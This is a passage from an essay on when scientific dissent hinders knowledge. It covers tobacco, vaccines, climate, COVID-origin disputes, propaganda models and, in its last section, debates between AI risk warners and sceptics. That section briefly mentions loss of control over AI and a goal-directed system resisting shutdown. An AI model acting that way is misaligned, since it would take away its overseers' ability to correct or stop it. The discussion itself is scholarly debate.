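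Ohnesorge describes one such choice, from a dispute over vinyl chloride, a chemical used to make plastic. A review had linked it to liver and brain cancer. Richard Doll, who had helped to show that smoking causes lung cancer, wrote a study with funding from the Chemical Manufacturers' Association. He argued for leaving brain cancers out of the calculation of deaths because only that review had proposed the link to brain cancer and nobody had tested it independently. Researchers normally should avoid testing an idea on the same data that suggested it. But leaving out the brain cancers also made the chemical look safer. Toxicologists later regarded the acceptance of Doll's findings as a failure, though it would have been hard to say at the time which standard he had broken.

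De Melo-Martín and Intemann also worry about how people will use a definition of inappropriate dissent. Nash (2018) replies, in *In defense of "targeting" some dissent about science*, that responses to dissent should depend on the context.

### Skewed research and publicity

These conditions may focus too much on motives and risk and too little on publicity. Le Bihan and Amadi (2016), in *Epistemically Detrimental Dissent*, argue that neither a political or economic agenda nor severe consequences are necessary or sufficient for dissent to hinder knowledge. They call these "contingent enabling factors" because they can help bring about inappropriate dissent in some circumstances but needn't be present. They think it matters more reliably whether somebody produces skewed science and whether somebody spreads it effectively to the public.

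For example, one researcher may leave out inconvenient data because an oil company is paying her, and another because he has spent thirty years defending a theory. If the omissions are the same and the same newspapers print the results, climate scientists will have the same work to do. The money may explain why the first researcher skewed her study, but it doesn't change the damage. Amadi (2017), in *Epistemically Detrimental Dissent in Climate Science*, adds that we can recognise a skewed study before we settle which values are allowed in science.

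This account handles false warnings much better. Wakefield drew attention to a claim that his 12 cases couldn't support, and journalists spread it. The account covers his case even though the claim hurt vaccine makers. It also explains why an industry study that nobody reads does no harm.

But severe consequences may matter more than Le Bihan and Amadi allow. Videos claiming that the Earth is flat have reached a very large audience with badly skewed arguments, yet geologists carry on with their work. No legislature summons them to defend the curvature of the Earth, because no industry or government would gain from people believing it is flat. Skewed research and publicity seem to hinder scientists mainly when somebody with power has a use for the result, as Biddle and Leuschner's example about Einstein was meant to show.

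The term "skewed" also raises the earlier difficulty. Doll's critics would say that he skewed the calculation by leaving out the brain cancers, and Doll could have said that the earlier review had skewed it by including them. Amadi may be right that we needn't settle every question about values first, but we do need some agreement about method to judge whether a calculation is skewed.

### Miller's three conditions

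Miller keeps the idea that some dissent distributes risk wrongly but drops the assumption that producers always gain from it. He points out that whether they gain depends on whether they make what causes the problem or what solves it. He calls dissent inappropriate if it fails any of three conditions.

The first condition is political legitimacy. People must have used a politically legitimate process to develop the dissenting view and, if they have adopted it as a basis for public action, to adopt it. Miller thinks this would rule out massive lobbying and require adequate representation of the public and of those affected. The details would vary by political culture.

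The second condition is fairness, which requires that the risks, harms and benefits of accepting the dissenting view be justly distributed. A powerless group shouldn't unjustly suffer the consequences if the dissenters turn out to be wrong. Miller doesn't say which distributions are just, because he thinks citizens and political philosophers should settle that in the usual ways.

The third is that the dissenters use workable evidential thresholds. The thresholds must allow researchers to make meaningful claims, and the dissenters must not knowingly make certain results very unlikely in advance. Miller takes his example, a test of genetically modified corn, from earlier work by Biddle. In 2001 an industry researcher fed ladybirds corn containing a toxin meant to kill rootworms. After eight days almost all the ladybirds were dead. In a later experiment the researcher stopped recording after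 seven days and concluded that the corn was safe for them.

The researcher knew when the ladybirds were likely to die, and so chose a seven-day test that could hardly detect the harm. That test might have been reasonable if nobody had known the timing. Even if something other than the corn had killed the first batch, the second experiment couldn't have shown that.

Researchers can also cheat in the opposite direction by stopping a study as soon as they like the results. Suppose someone tests a useless drug, checks the results at five equally spaced points, and stops at the first difference that is significant at the 5 per cent level. The chance of announcing an effect is then about 14 per cent. A reader who sees only the final significance level will not know that the chance was this high.

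The third condition is the best of the three. It covers the insensitive rats and Philip Morris's rule about odds ratios without requiring anyone to identify a broken convention. It also allows a dissenter to argue that the threshold for a poison should be 7 per cent instead of 5 per cent. Miller sees this as an advantage over Wilholt's view because he thinks a conventional threshold may itself distribute risk unfairly.

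The table applies the three accounts to cases discussed so far.

| Case | All four conditions of 2015 | Skewed research and effective publicity | Failing any condition of 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco companies' denial in the 1990s | Inappropriate | Inappropriate | Inappropriate |
| South African AIDS denial | No verdict | Inappropriate | Inappropriate |
| Wakefield's claim about vaccines and autism | No verdict | Inappropriate | Inappropriate |
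| A shoddy attack on Einstein that nobody reads | No verdict | Not inappropriate | Inappropriate if its thresholds are unworkable |

The last row shows a problem with Miller's approach. Because failing one condition is enough to make dissent inappropriate, he has to condemn a crank whose bad statistics have no effect on physics. This is odd if inappropriate dissent is dissent that hinders knowledge. The same problem affects political legitimacy. Suppose a university team does an excellent study that casts doubt on a hazard, and the industry concerned then promotes the study through massive lobbying. The lobbying may be scandalous, but it doesn't make the study less informative.

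### When each side predicts a different harm

To judge whether a risk is fair, we have to know what the risk is, and the two sides may disagree about that too. AIDS denialists said that the drugs themselves caused the symptoms that doctors blamed on HIV. Treatment exposed patients to an unfair risk if the denialists were right, and withholding it was unfair if the doctors were right. We can't use the fairness condition to decide which of them was right.

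Miller proposes that we then use the predictions of whichever side's view is more likely to rest on knowledge. He had earlier argued that a consensus rests on knowledge when knowledge is the best explanation of it. This means ruling out other explanations, such as that the experts agreed for reasons unrelated to truth, were right by luck, or were all misled in the same way.

Miller gives three signs that knowledge is the best explanation of a consensus. The experts mean the same things by their terms and share basic assumptions. The evidence for their view seems to come from several methods. The people who agree are socially diverse, including men and women, liberals and conservatives, and researchers from both companies and public institutions. A consensus can still be based on knowledge despite some dissent, if personal or financial interests explain the dissent better than knowledge does.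 Miller thinks the consensus on HIV meets these conditions and that personal investment and political support best explain Duesberg's dissent, although he says he has no space to present the evidence.

Miller's rule works well for leaded petrol. By 1965, decades of studies supported the view that ordinary lead levels were safe, but the industry had paid for those studies, and many relied on the same mistaken idea of what was normal. The consensus lacked independent evidence and a sufficiently diverse group of researchers. The rule would therefore have given officials good reason not to rely on it, even before anyone had proved Patterson right.

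The rule works less well for stomach ulcers. Before Marshall and Warren, doctors in many countries and institutions agreed that acid and stress caused ulcers, and drugs that reduced acid did help ulcers heal. Someone applying the three signs in 1982 would probably have concluded that the consensus rested on knowledge. Miller can accept this, because his signs are only meant to make knowledge likely. But officials who use the rule should expect that it will sometimes lead them to dismiss dissenters who are right.

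Miller's rule can also give no answer. Miller says that neither Copernicus nor his opponents knew whether the Earth moved, because Copernicus couldn't explain some obvious difficulties and the Church had stopped people from exploring alternatives. This seems a fair judgment of the sixteenth century, but an official who must decide about a new product can't stop at concluding that nobody knows. In 1925 neither Henderson nor Kehoe knew what leaded exhaust would do to people on the street. The rule helps least when a hazard is new and little studied, which is when officials most need help.

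### Can an unfair risk make a claim less credible?

One objection to the fairness condition is that a claim can be true even if accepting it would put the wrong people at risk. Miller answers that scientific claims reflect the value judgments researchers made in reaching them, so if those judgments are flawed, the claims are too.

This is right about some cases. If Dow's pathologists had counted every doubtful growth as harmless because they cared only about Dow, their values would have affected the evidence itself, and their total would have been a poor guide to the danger of dioxin. But the fairness condition is about who would suffer after people accept a claim, and the distribution of harm can be unfair even if the research was excellent.

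Suppose a health agency lists the solvent from the earlier examples as toxic on thin evidence. The firm then pays for a large, well-run study with a 1 per cent chance of missing the hazard and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. The study finds no hazard. If the solvent was equally likely to be harmful or harmless before the study, the probability that it is harmful is now about 1 per cent. The firm dissents from the agency's conclusion. If the firm is wrong, its workers will get liver disease and won't be able to prove in court what caused it. This distributes risk unfairly, so the dissent is inappropriate by Miller's condition.

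If the legislature sets up a generous fund for sick workers and makes the firm pay for it, the risk may become fair, in which case the dissent becomes appropriate. But nobody has collected new data, and the solvent is as likely to be harmful as it was before. Fairness therefore can't be a measure of how good the evidence is.

Miller considers a more fanciful example, in which a villain threatens to destroy the northern hemisphere if people accept that germs cause disease. He replies that this risk doesn't really come from the theory, since the villain could have picked any other theory. He adds that it would be hard to find a case in which the risk is a consequence of accepting the theory. But the solvent is such a case, since accepting that it is safe will lead to workers breathing it.

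Unfairness can affect how much evidence we should demand, which is close to what Rudner argued. Someone who thinks a missed hazard is ten times as bad as a false alarm would, as before, restrict the solvent above a 9 per cent probability of harm. Counting the workers' illness twice as heavily because they would get no compensation lowers that threshold to about 5 per cent. The firm's study leaves a probability of harm below both thresholds. If it had left a 7 per cent probability, the missing compensation would have been a reason to reject the firm's conclusion. Miller's condition would be more defensible if it made dissent inappropriate when the evidence for the dissent is too weak to justify the unfair risk it would create.

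Sikorski (2024) rejects the whole approach, arguing that if moral or political values can help justify scientific claims, we must also accept some disturbing practices as legitimate, including bias in favour of whoever funds the research. Miller can reply that he allows only fair values, and that a firm's wish to profit at its workers' expense isn't one of them. But Miller then has to make a political judgment before he can say whether research is good, so people who disagree about politics will also disagree about the research.

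One can agree with Rudner that evidence alone doesn't fix a threshold and still deny that social values should fix it. The preprint *Inductive Risk* treats these as two separate premises and examines each. Sikorski and Miller disagree about the second premise, that social values should fix the threshold.

### Gender bias and police shootings

Philosophers have since used the idea of inappropriate dissent for disputes with no product or producer. In *Scientific Expertise and a Scientific Expert Epistemic Injustice*, Smith (2025) applies it to pseudoscience and science denial in general. In *How Dissent on Gender Bias in Academia Affects Science and Society*, Leuschner and Fernández Pinto (2021) apply it to the psychologists Stephen Ceci and Wendy Williams, who doubt that universities still discriminate much against women in science. Leuschner and Fernández Pinto argue that the two psychologists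 draw conclusions that go beyond their evidence and ignore basic objections to their methods. They also think such dissent makes bias worse and contributes to attacks on researchers who study it.

Whatever their faults, these studies don't look much like the tobacco case. In 2015 Williams and Ceci reported hiring experiments in which professors preferred women to men by two to one for permanent-track posts in science. Another team had reported in 2012 that science professors favoured male students. Both findings could be true, because professors may treat students and future colleagues differently. It is also unclear who the producers are. Universities would suffer some of the harm if they wrongly concluded that they discriminate, but so would male applicants, who are members of the public.

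The same two philosophers then examined whether American police are more ready to shoot Black people than white people. They looked at a simulator study of 80 officers and a study by the economist Roland Fryer. Fryer found large racial differences in the use of lesser force. Even when officers reported that the person had complied and was not arrested, Black people were 21 per cent more likely to experience some force. But he found no racial difference in shootings. In his data from Houston, police were 27 per cent less likely to shoot at Black people than at others, although the difference was not statistically significant.

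A serious objection to this result is that equal rates of shootings per stop can hide a large bias. Suppose police stop 1,000 white people, of whom 100 threaten an officer. They also stop 1,000 Black people, but on weaker grounds, so only 50 threaten an officer. If officers shoot ten people in each group, the rate is 1 per cent of stops for both, but they have shot one white person for every ten threats and one Black person for every five. Houston may also have been unusual, since its police chief had openly fought racism in the force.

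The two philosophers concluded that the studies met the first two of the 2015 conditions but only partly met the third and fourth. They thought the studies broke a standard by claiming more than the data supported. They did not want such research to stop, but wanted the researchers to describe it more carefully because right-wing media had used it to deny that there was a problem.

Careful description is good advice, but it makes the second condition much easier to meet. Many scientists overstate their findings, including those who defend the accepted view. If overstatement is enough to break a conventional standard, the condition no longer separates the rat study from ordinary research that overstates its findings. Fryer had also named the two main weaknesses himself in 2018, the year before his paper appeared in a journal. Police choose whom to stop, and they write the reports. His critics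 could then explain why shootings per stop are the wrong figure to compare, which is useful to know about police records. They might not have explained it so clearly if he had withheld his result.

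## Since 2014: whether inappropriate dissenters may be exposed or excluded

Fryer's critics answered him in print, which is the mildest response to an objection that somebody considers harmful. Harsher responses do more to stop a dissenter but are harder to undo if the dissenter was right. The table lists responses from mildest to harshest.

| Measure | Example | Cost if the dissenter was right |
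|---|---|---|
| Answering | Cornfield's group replied to Fisher about smoking | Some scientists' time |
| Disclosing funding | A journal prints who paid for a study | Readers may discount good work |
| Labelling | Critics call someone a denialist or a conspiracy theorist | Readers dismiss the argument before hearing it |
| Refusing publication or a platform | Facebook removed posts saying that COVID-19 was man-made | Few people see the evidence |
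| Legal penalty | In 2006 a US judge held that tobacco companies had broken racketeering law by deceiving the public about smoking | Other dissenters keep quiet |

The judge in the tobacco case relied heavily on the companies' own files to find that they had knowingly deceived people. Her ruling does not support punishing someone for sincere but shoddy research.

People who act against inappropriate dissent can also mistake honest objections for manufactured ones. Suppose 20 of 100 objections to a finding are manufactured. A careful reviewer catches 16 of them but also wrongly flags 8 of the 80 honest ones, so a third of the objections she flags are honest. Publishing who paid for each objection would do the 8 honest dissenters little harm, but keeping them out of the journals would deprive everyone of whatever they had found.

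### Leuschner's case for exposure

In *Is it appropriate to "target" inappropriate dissent?* (2018), Leuschner argues that somebody must expose manufactured dissent, because otherwise people can't identify the dissent that harms inquiry. She accepts that the worry about disqualifying dissenters unfairly is reasonable. Her targets are contrarians who attack climate science as a whole, many of them as part of an organised campaign. She explicitly leaves out climate scientists who doubt their own models.

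Answering objections is a core scientific virtue, but Leuschner thinks contrarians exploit it to slow climate scientists down. If she is right, the mildest measure in the table isn't enough on its own.

She also set out to show that attacks had made climate scientists more cautious, which she and Biddle had only suspected in 2015. She cites, among other research, a 2015 paper in which Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues argued that scientists had adopted the contrarians' talk of a "pause" in global warming. The psychologists Srdan Medimorec and Gordon Pennycook compared the wording of an Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change report with a rival report by sceptics, and found that the panel wrote more cautiously. William Freudenburg and Violetta Muselli examined newspaper reports of new climate findings, which were more than twenty times as likely to suggest that the problem was worse than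 expected as to suggest that it was milder. If earlier estimates had leaned neither way, the surprises should have been more evenly divided.

All this could mean that scientists were intimidated, but there are other possible explanations. The panel tells its authors to use set phrases for uncertainty, and hundreds of people have to agree on its reports. Scientists also had ordinary reasons to study a few years of slower warming. To separate the effect of the attacks from these other causes, researchers would need to compare scientists who were attacked with similar scientists who weren't.

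There is more direct evidence that the attacks happened. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Subterranean War on Science*, researchers who had been targets describe public abuse, legal threats, vexatious freedom-of-information requests and pressure on journal editors. *Epistemic corruption and manufactured doubt* (2017) adds that hostile criticism can encourage bad intellectual habits in the people who work under it. This is plausible, because a scientist who has answered fifty worthless letters may not read the next one carefully, even if it contains a good point.

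### Kitcher's "Millian argument"

On the ethical question, Leuschner draws on what Kitcher called a "Millian argument against the freedom of inquiry". In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), Kitcher read Mill as valuing free inquiry because it serves a more basic freedom, each person's freedom to choose how to live. If some research damages that freedom for people who already have little of it, Mill's reason for protecting research becomes a reason against doing that research.

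Kitcher was thinking of research into whether a disadvantaged race or sex has less natural ability. He argued that prejudice makes people overrate evidence for such claims, and that the group would lose much more from people believing the claim than it would gain from their rejecting it. Suppose that 5 in 100 studies would actually support the claim, but biased readers would think that 40 did. If the group loses 10 units each time people believe the claim and gains 1 each time they reject it, an average study is worth 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45 units to the group when readers are fair, but 0.6 − 4 = −3.4 units when they are biased.

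Kitcher concluded that researchers may have a moral duty not to do such research, but he opposed a legal ban because people would take it as a sign that officials were hiding an uncomfortable truth.

In the climate case, the people with most to lose are those whom floods and droughts will hit hardest, and well-funded publicity leads the public to overrate the sceptics' objections. But a belief that some group has less ability hurts its members whether or not it is true, whereas doubt about global warming hurts people only if the doubt is mistaken. If warming were harmless, the sceptics would be saving poor countries a great deal of money. We therefore need to know that dissenters are probably wrong before we can use Kitcher's argument against them. We do know this about people who deny that humans are warming the planet. If the dispute is about a new product that hardly anyone has studied,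 using the argument would mean assuming that the dissenters are wrong.

### The case against targeting

In *The Fight Against Doubt*, de Melo-Martín and Intemann argue that the usual measures against dissent don't work and may make matters worse, partly because any test strict enough to exclude the bad dissenters will also exclude good scientists. Furman's review of the book gives two of their examples. A rule against scientists with money at stake would have excluded Paul Offit, a leading defender of vaccine safety who has investments in the vaccine industry, and Rajendra Pachauri, a former chair of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change who had investments in alternative energy.

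This objection is strong against exclusion but weak against disclosure, since a journal can print Offit's investments and still publish his research. But disclosure only works if people stick to what they can document. Michael Siegel, a tobacco researcher, had testified for smoking bans in more than 50 cities when he began to criticise anti-smoking groups for exaggerating how quickly second-hand smoke harms the heart. By his own account in *Is the tobacco control movement misrepresenting the acute cardiovascular health effects*, people called him a traitor and accused him of taking tobacco money, and the organisers of a tobacco policy mailing list expelled him. Decades of real tobacco money gave his colleagues some excuse for suspicion, but they could have checked his claim about the heart without knowing anything about his income.

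De Melo-Martín and Intemann also think that targeting bad dissent does not address the main problem, because people can tolerate a good deal of it as long as they trust scientists. Furman says President Mbeki looked for other sources because he suspected AIDS researchers of at least implicit racism. Silencing Duesberg would not have removed that suspicion and might have confirmed it. Furman concludes that without mistrust the dissent would have been irrelevant. But mistrust alone would not have led Mbeki to believe that AZT was poison. He got that idea from Brink's manuscript and from the dissenting scientists he read afterwards, so the mistrust and the dissenters were probably both necessary to produce the policy.

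To build trust, de Melo-Martín and Intemann recommend that scientists state their value judgments openly, give the public ways to criticise them and recruit more diverse colleagues. Furman doubts that laypeople could use this openness. For example, statisticians who measure consumer prices must decide how much weight to give different kinds of household, and only someone who knows economics would notice that this is a value judgment. She is more hopeful about disputes over policy. The FDA found an emergency contraceptive safe for females of all ages, but girls under 17 still needed a prescription until the courts intervened. More safety data would not have persuaded someone who supported that restriction on moral grounds, and calling that person a science denier would have been a mistake.

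### Misleading officials with true results

A propagandist may not need bad studies at all. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, built a computer model of the tobacco industry's methods, and in one version the propagandist only passes on other people's honest results. The model works as follows:

1. Scientists compare an old treatment that works half the time with a new one that works slightly more often, say 55 per cent of the time. They know only that the new one is slightly better or slightly worse.
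2. Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief in the new treatment. In every round, those who favour it try it on a fixed number of patients. The others use the old treatment and learn nothing about the new one.
3. Scientists share results with their contacts and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.
4. Officials do no research. They start out doubting the new treatment, hear from some of the scientists and update their beliefs in the same way.
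5. The propagandist sees every result and sends the officials only those in which the new treatment did worse than the old one's average.

The propagandist can find plenty of material in small studies. If a treatment works 55 per cent of the time, about 26 per cent of ten-patient trials will have fewer than five successes. Suppose ten such trials have 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7 and 7 successes. An official who knows that the true rate is either 55 or 45 per cent multiplies the odds that it is 55 per cent by 55/45 for each success and by 45/55 for each failure. The table gives her final belief that the rate is 55 per cent if she starts at 25 per cent.

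| Trials the official sees | Belief that the new treatment is better |
|---|---|
| All ten | 71% |
| Two typical ones, with 5 and 6 successes | 33% |
| Those two, plus the three that the propagandist picks | 9% |

The official's mistake is to treat the trials the propagandist selected as a fair sample. She reasons correctly from each trial, and nobody has lied to her about any of them.

Weatherall and colleagues ran the model about a thousand times for each combination of settings. In many runs, the scientists became almost certain of the truth while the officials became almost certain of the opposite. Officials did better if they listened to more scientists, if the treatments differed more or if each trial included more patients. With 1,000 patients per trial, fewer than one trial in a thousand would mislead in the example above. But hiring more scientists often didn't help officials who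 still listened to the same number, because it gave the propagandist more misleading results to choose from.

After each round of research, an official's average belief is roughly her previous belief multiplied by two factors, one above 1 from the scientists' evidence and one below 1 from the propagandist's selection. If the product of these factors is below 1, each round moves her further from the truth. This complicates Mill's case for keeping a debate open. Scientists in such models often do better if they disagree for longer, because they are less likely to settle early on a wrong answer, but the delay can leave the public worse off.

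In another version, the propagandist pays for research and publishes only the convenient results. The best strategy is to fund the smallest possible studies. With 1,000 patients, the propagandist could run 1,000 one-patient trials and publish the roughly 450 failures. Journalists can have a milder effect without meaning to. When a journalist in the model always reported one result from each side, officials still moved towards the truth, but much more slowly than if they had seen all the evidence.

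Weatherall and colleagues acknowledge that a model can't establish that any of this happened with tobacco, and they rely on historians for that. The officials in their model are easier to fool than many real ones because they never suspect that somebody has selected the evidence. In the main version, they count a result twice if it reaches them from both a scientist and the propagandist. Removing the double counting weakened the propagandist but didn't change the general pattern.

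The model gives Leuschner some support, because checking studies one at a time would not catch this propagandist. Independent scientists did the research, so they would have no industry funding to disclose. Exposing whoever is choosing the studies would help, but collecting every study on the question, as a systematic review tries to do, would help more. Reviewers can't do this if a company holds the data. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) raises this problem for social media, search engines and AI, where the companies that regulators might restrict also control the data researchers need.

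Even a complete collection of sound studies can mislead if the studies answer the wrong question. *Industrial Distraction* (Freeborn and O'Connor, 2024) describes how companies fund accurate and often good research that draws attention to some other cause of a problem. One of its examples, reported by Northeastern University, is Coca-Cola, which helped pay for a non-profit that emphasised lack of exercise as a cause of obesity. Exercise does affect weight, but a reader who hears only about exercise may conclude that sugary drinks matter less than they do. Similarly, the tobacco industry supported Wilhelm Hueper's research, which correctly linked asbestos to lung cancer. Refusing to publish that research would have deprived asbestos workers of a true warning, so the sensible response was to publish it and also report how many lung cancers smoking caused.

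### Does warning the public work?

Exposing inappropriate dissenters is supposed to protect the public, and several experiments have tested whether people need protection and whether warnings provide it. Aklin and Urpelainen (2014), in *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, surveyed 1,000 Americans and varied what respondents heard about scientists' agreement on an environmental problem. Hearing of even a small sceptical minority made people less sure that the problem existed and less willing to support action. Support was highest among people who heard nothing about the scientific debate, apparently because they assumed that nearly all scientists agreed.

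This explains why a company would pay for a handful of dissenters. But we can't tell from the experiment whether the participants made a mistake. It is reasonable to become less confident on hearing that some experts disagree, and an honest minority would have had the same effect as a hired one. Hiding all dissent would keep support high for bad policies as well as good ones.

Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017), in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, tested whether a warning could protect people against misleading arguments. They call this inoculation because people see a weakened form of a misleading argument before the full one. Their first experiment randomly divided 714 Americans into five groups, four of which read a news article that gave climate scientists and contrarians equal space. Before the article, some participants read an explanation of how tobacco companies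 had staged a false debate, some read that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, and some read both. All five groups then estimated how many climate scientists agree.

| Group | Average estimate of agreement |
|---|---|
| No article | 68.9% |
| Article only | 63.5% |
| Warning, then article | 70.0% |
| Consensus figure, then article | 86.1% |
| Both, then article | 83.9% |

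The warning cancelled the effect of the article, but giving people the figure did far more. In a second experiment with 392 people, the misleading text described a petition against the climate consensus that had 31,000 signatures and was open to anyone with a science degree. Readers who received no warning put agreement at 44.5 per cent, while those warned beforehand with a text about cigarette advertisements that cited thousands of doctors put it at 51.6 per cent. Averaged over all participants, this difference could have been due to chance. It was clearer that the petition mainly swayed strong supporters of free markets and that the warning prevented this.

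People's estimates of agreement changed more than their other beliefs. In the first experiment, the consensus figure had no statistically significant effect on whether people accepted human-caused warming or supported climate policy. *The "Gateway Belief" illusion* reaches a similar conclusion about an earlier study, whose data showed that a consensus message changed estimates of agreement but did not show that it changed anything else. Cook and colleagues questioned people right after they read the material, so they couldn't tell how long any benefit lasted.

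A larger test, *Inoculation discourages consumption of news from unreliable sources* (Chun, Durbin and colleagues, 2024), had less encouraging results. It adapted the warning about fake experts, added a paragraph on genetically modified food, and gave it to about half of 3,007 Americans. The warning made people more likely to choose a reliable headline from four about climate: 73.4 per cent of those who had read it did so, compared with 63.6 per cent of the others. When participants then read a misleading article, it misled those who had read the warning somewhat less, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Chun and colleagues also cite a German repeat of the 2017 experiment that found almost no effect.

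The warning also made people less likely to believe one of the four accurate headlines, which reported that 90 Nobel laureates considered genetically modified food safe. People who had learned to distrust impressive lists of names may have taken the laureates for fake experts. The effect was small, but this is the kind of mistake that de Melo-Martín and Intemann worry about.

### The *Lancet* letter on the origin of COVID-19

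In February 2020, seven weeks after China reported a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan, 27 scientists published a letter in *The Lancet* supporting their Chinese colleagues. They wrote that they "strongly condemn conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin". Taken literally, this condemns only claims that somebody made the virus. But a natural virus could also have escaped from a laboratory studying it, and many readers took the letter to dismiss that idea too. The genetic studies the signatories cited, which pointed to wildlife, were good evidence about the virus's ancestors but couldn't show where the first person caught it.

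The signatories declared no competing interests. Peter Daszak, who had drafted the letter, ran EcoHealth Alliance, a New York research organisation. It had passed about $600,000 of US government money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology for work on bat coronaviruses. A leak from that institute would have been a disaster for his organisation. In November 2020 the campaign group US Right to Know published emails in which Daszak said he didn't want the letter to be identifiable as coming from any one organisation.

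In May 2021, 18 scientists wrote in *Science* that an accidental release and a natural spillover both remained viable explanations. Later that month Facebook ended its policy, announced in February, of removing posts that called the virus man-made. In June *The Lancet* published an addendum to the letter but did not withdraw it. The editors had invited all 27 signatories to reconsider their declarations, and they printed a much fuller one from Daszak that described his organisation's work in China.

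The signatories' reason for their strong language resembles Kitcher's argument. They feared that rumours would spread prejudice and damage cooperation with China, and people of Asian descent did face abuse during the pandemic. But dismissing a real leak could also have done the public great harm, because knowing how one pandemic began could help prevent another. Daszak's case shows that people who condemn dissent should disclose their interests too. His interests don't show that the virus came from a laboratory, any more than Offit's investments show that vaccines are dangerous. The label "conspiracy theory" did more damage than an ordinary mistake would have, because it discouraged others from looking for evidence that might have corrected it.

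Scientists still haven't settled where the virus came from. Many of the earliest known patients lived near a Wuhan market that sold live wild animals, and researchers later found genetic material from the virus and from susceptible animals in the same market samples. Nobody has found an infected animal from the market or shown that a Wuhan laboratory held the virus before the outbreak. In June 2025 an advisory group to the World Health Organization reported that the available evidence favoured a spillover from animals. The group could not rule out a laboratory leak because China had not supplied the records it had requested. American intelligence agencies have reached different conclusions, mostly with low confidence. Since April 2025 the White House has presented a leak as the true origin on its website, so an American scientist who defends the *Lancet* letter's conclusion is now dissenting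 from her own government.

In *Censorship and Suppression of Covid-19 Heterodoxy* (Shir-Raz, Elisha and colleagues, 2022), other scientists and doctors who disputed official positions on COVID-19 describe being censored and having their careers damaged. Their accounts are evidence that exclusion happened, but we would have to examine each dissenting claim to know whether excluding it was a mistake.

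Expert bodies can also handle dissent by publishing it. Shortly before the World Health Organization's group reported, one member resigned and three others asked for their names to be removed. Readers can tell from a missing name that somebody disagreed, but not why. *Information and deliberation in the Covid-19 crisis and in the climate crisis* recommends that expert committees publish minority reports, much as US Supreme Court judges publish dissenting opinions. The dissenters would then have to set out their evidence where the majority could answer it, and officials could act on the majority's advice in the meantime.

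## From 2009: AI risk warners, sceptics and the missing consensus

A minority report would have been useful in 2009, when a panel of prominent computer scientists considered whether people might one day lose control of AI and was mostly unconvinced. Anyone who warned of this was then dissenting from the experts. Within about ten years, some of the people giving such warnings were calling their opponents deniers and comparing them with tobacco companies. AI risk warners think a danger from AI is serious enough to act on now, while AI risk sceptics think the danger, usually a catastrophic one, is unlikely or unproven.

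### The 2009 panel

Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up the panel in 2008 and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI wanted it to address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures". AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members. After months of emails and phone calls, they met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of altering genes.

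One subgroup examined the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves. Horvitz and Selman's interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), describes "overall skepticism" about such an explosion and about large-scale loss of control. "Overall" suggests that somebody disagreed, but readers can't tell who or why. The subgroup suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists were comfortable. Some panellists also wanted research to define an intelligence explosion better, to help people judge how likely one was. If nobody had yet defined it well enough to study, the panel can't have had much evidence that it was unlikely.

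The chairs associated the alarm with the general public, futurists and science-fiction writers, but the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing, had described an intelligence explosion in 1965. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years after the panel, Selman recalls that the warnings "came from outside AI" and had seemed too alarmist. By then a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines were starting to see and hear. Neural networks had made this possible once researchers had enough data and computing power. Selman admits that researchers had not predicted this and that many had given up on neural networks.

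So AI researchers had been poor judges of how fast their field would move. This doesn't prove the warners right about loss of control, since faster progress only brings the danger closer if there is one. The panel at least led to further work. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces that long-term project back to the panel. By contrast, the public investigation of leaded petrol lapsed after 1926.

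### Scepticism as a political tool

In 2018 Baum announced two papers on superintelligence (AI much more intelligent than people) in the *October Newsletter* of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which he directs. The first examined whether anyone might use scepticism about superintelligence as a political tool, and the second looked for ways to prevent and correct misinformation.

Baum separated intellectual scepticism, which aims at understanding, from politicised scepticism, which aims at something else, such as avoiding regulation. AI companies could use politicised scepticism as tobacco firms did. Academics might also play down superintelligence to protect their funding, because exaggerated promises had led to cuts in AI research before. He found only hints that either was happening, thought much of the scepticism was honest, and accepted that it might be correct. He also noted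 that a company could express concern about superintelligence to look responsible and avoid regulation that way, so we can't tell which side a company will take just from knowing that it wants to avoid regulation.

Because Baum's distinction depends on motives, it has the same weakness as the test of bad faith. A professor may sincerely think superintelligence is impossible and also want to keep her grant. But Baum points out a real difference from tobacco. Many of the people who understand AI best are building it, whereas the main experts on whether tobacco caused cancer were not the people growing it. Knowledgeable people with nothing at stake are therefore harder to find in AI.

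### Whom Yampolskiy would discount

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, is much less cautious than Baum. His *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) calls the sceptics "very smart, ethical human beings" and then gives reasons to discount what they say. If these reasons are good, they should apply to warners as well.

One is that many sceptics are not experts. Yampolskiy says we ignore business executives and lawyers when they talk about cancer, yet listen to psychologists, web developers and "professional atheists" on AI safety. He accepts that unqualified people join in on both sides. But he later endorses advice to persuade audiences by citing "credible individuals" such as Stephen Hawking, a physicist, and Bill Gates, a business executive. He also defends safety researchers who don't write code, arguing that people don't need to work in a laboratory to understand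 that a biological weapon could start a pandemic. This is a good defence, but it also applies to the web developers he criticises.

Sceptics who are AI researchers don't satisfy him either, because most of them don't specialise in safety. He compares them to an expert on cement who gives opinions about where to put emergency exits. The comparison is partly fair, because people can build excellent image-recognition software without asking how a system with goals might resist attempts to switch it off. But if only safety researchers count, the way people choose their field largely determines the result, because those who think AI is dangerous are more likely to go into safety. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 AI researchers expect a catastrophe. Half of those 100 go into safety research, as do 1 in 100 of the others. The safety field then has 59 members, and 50 of them, or 85 per cent, expect a catastrophe,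 compared with 10 per cent of all the researchers.

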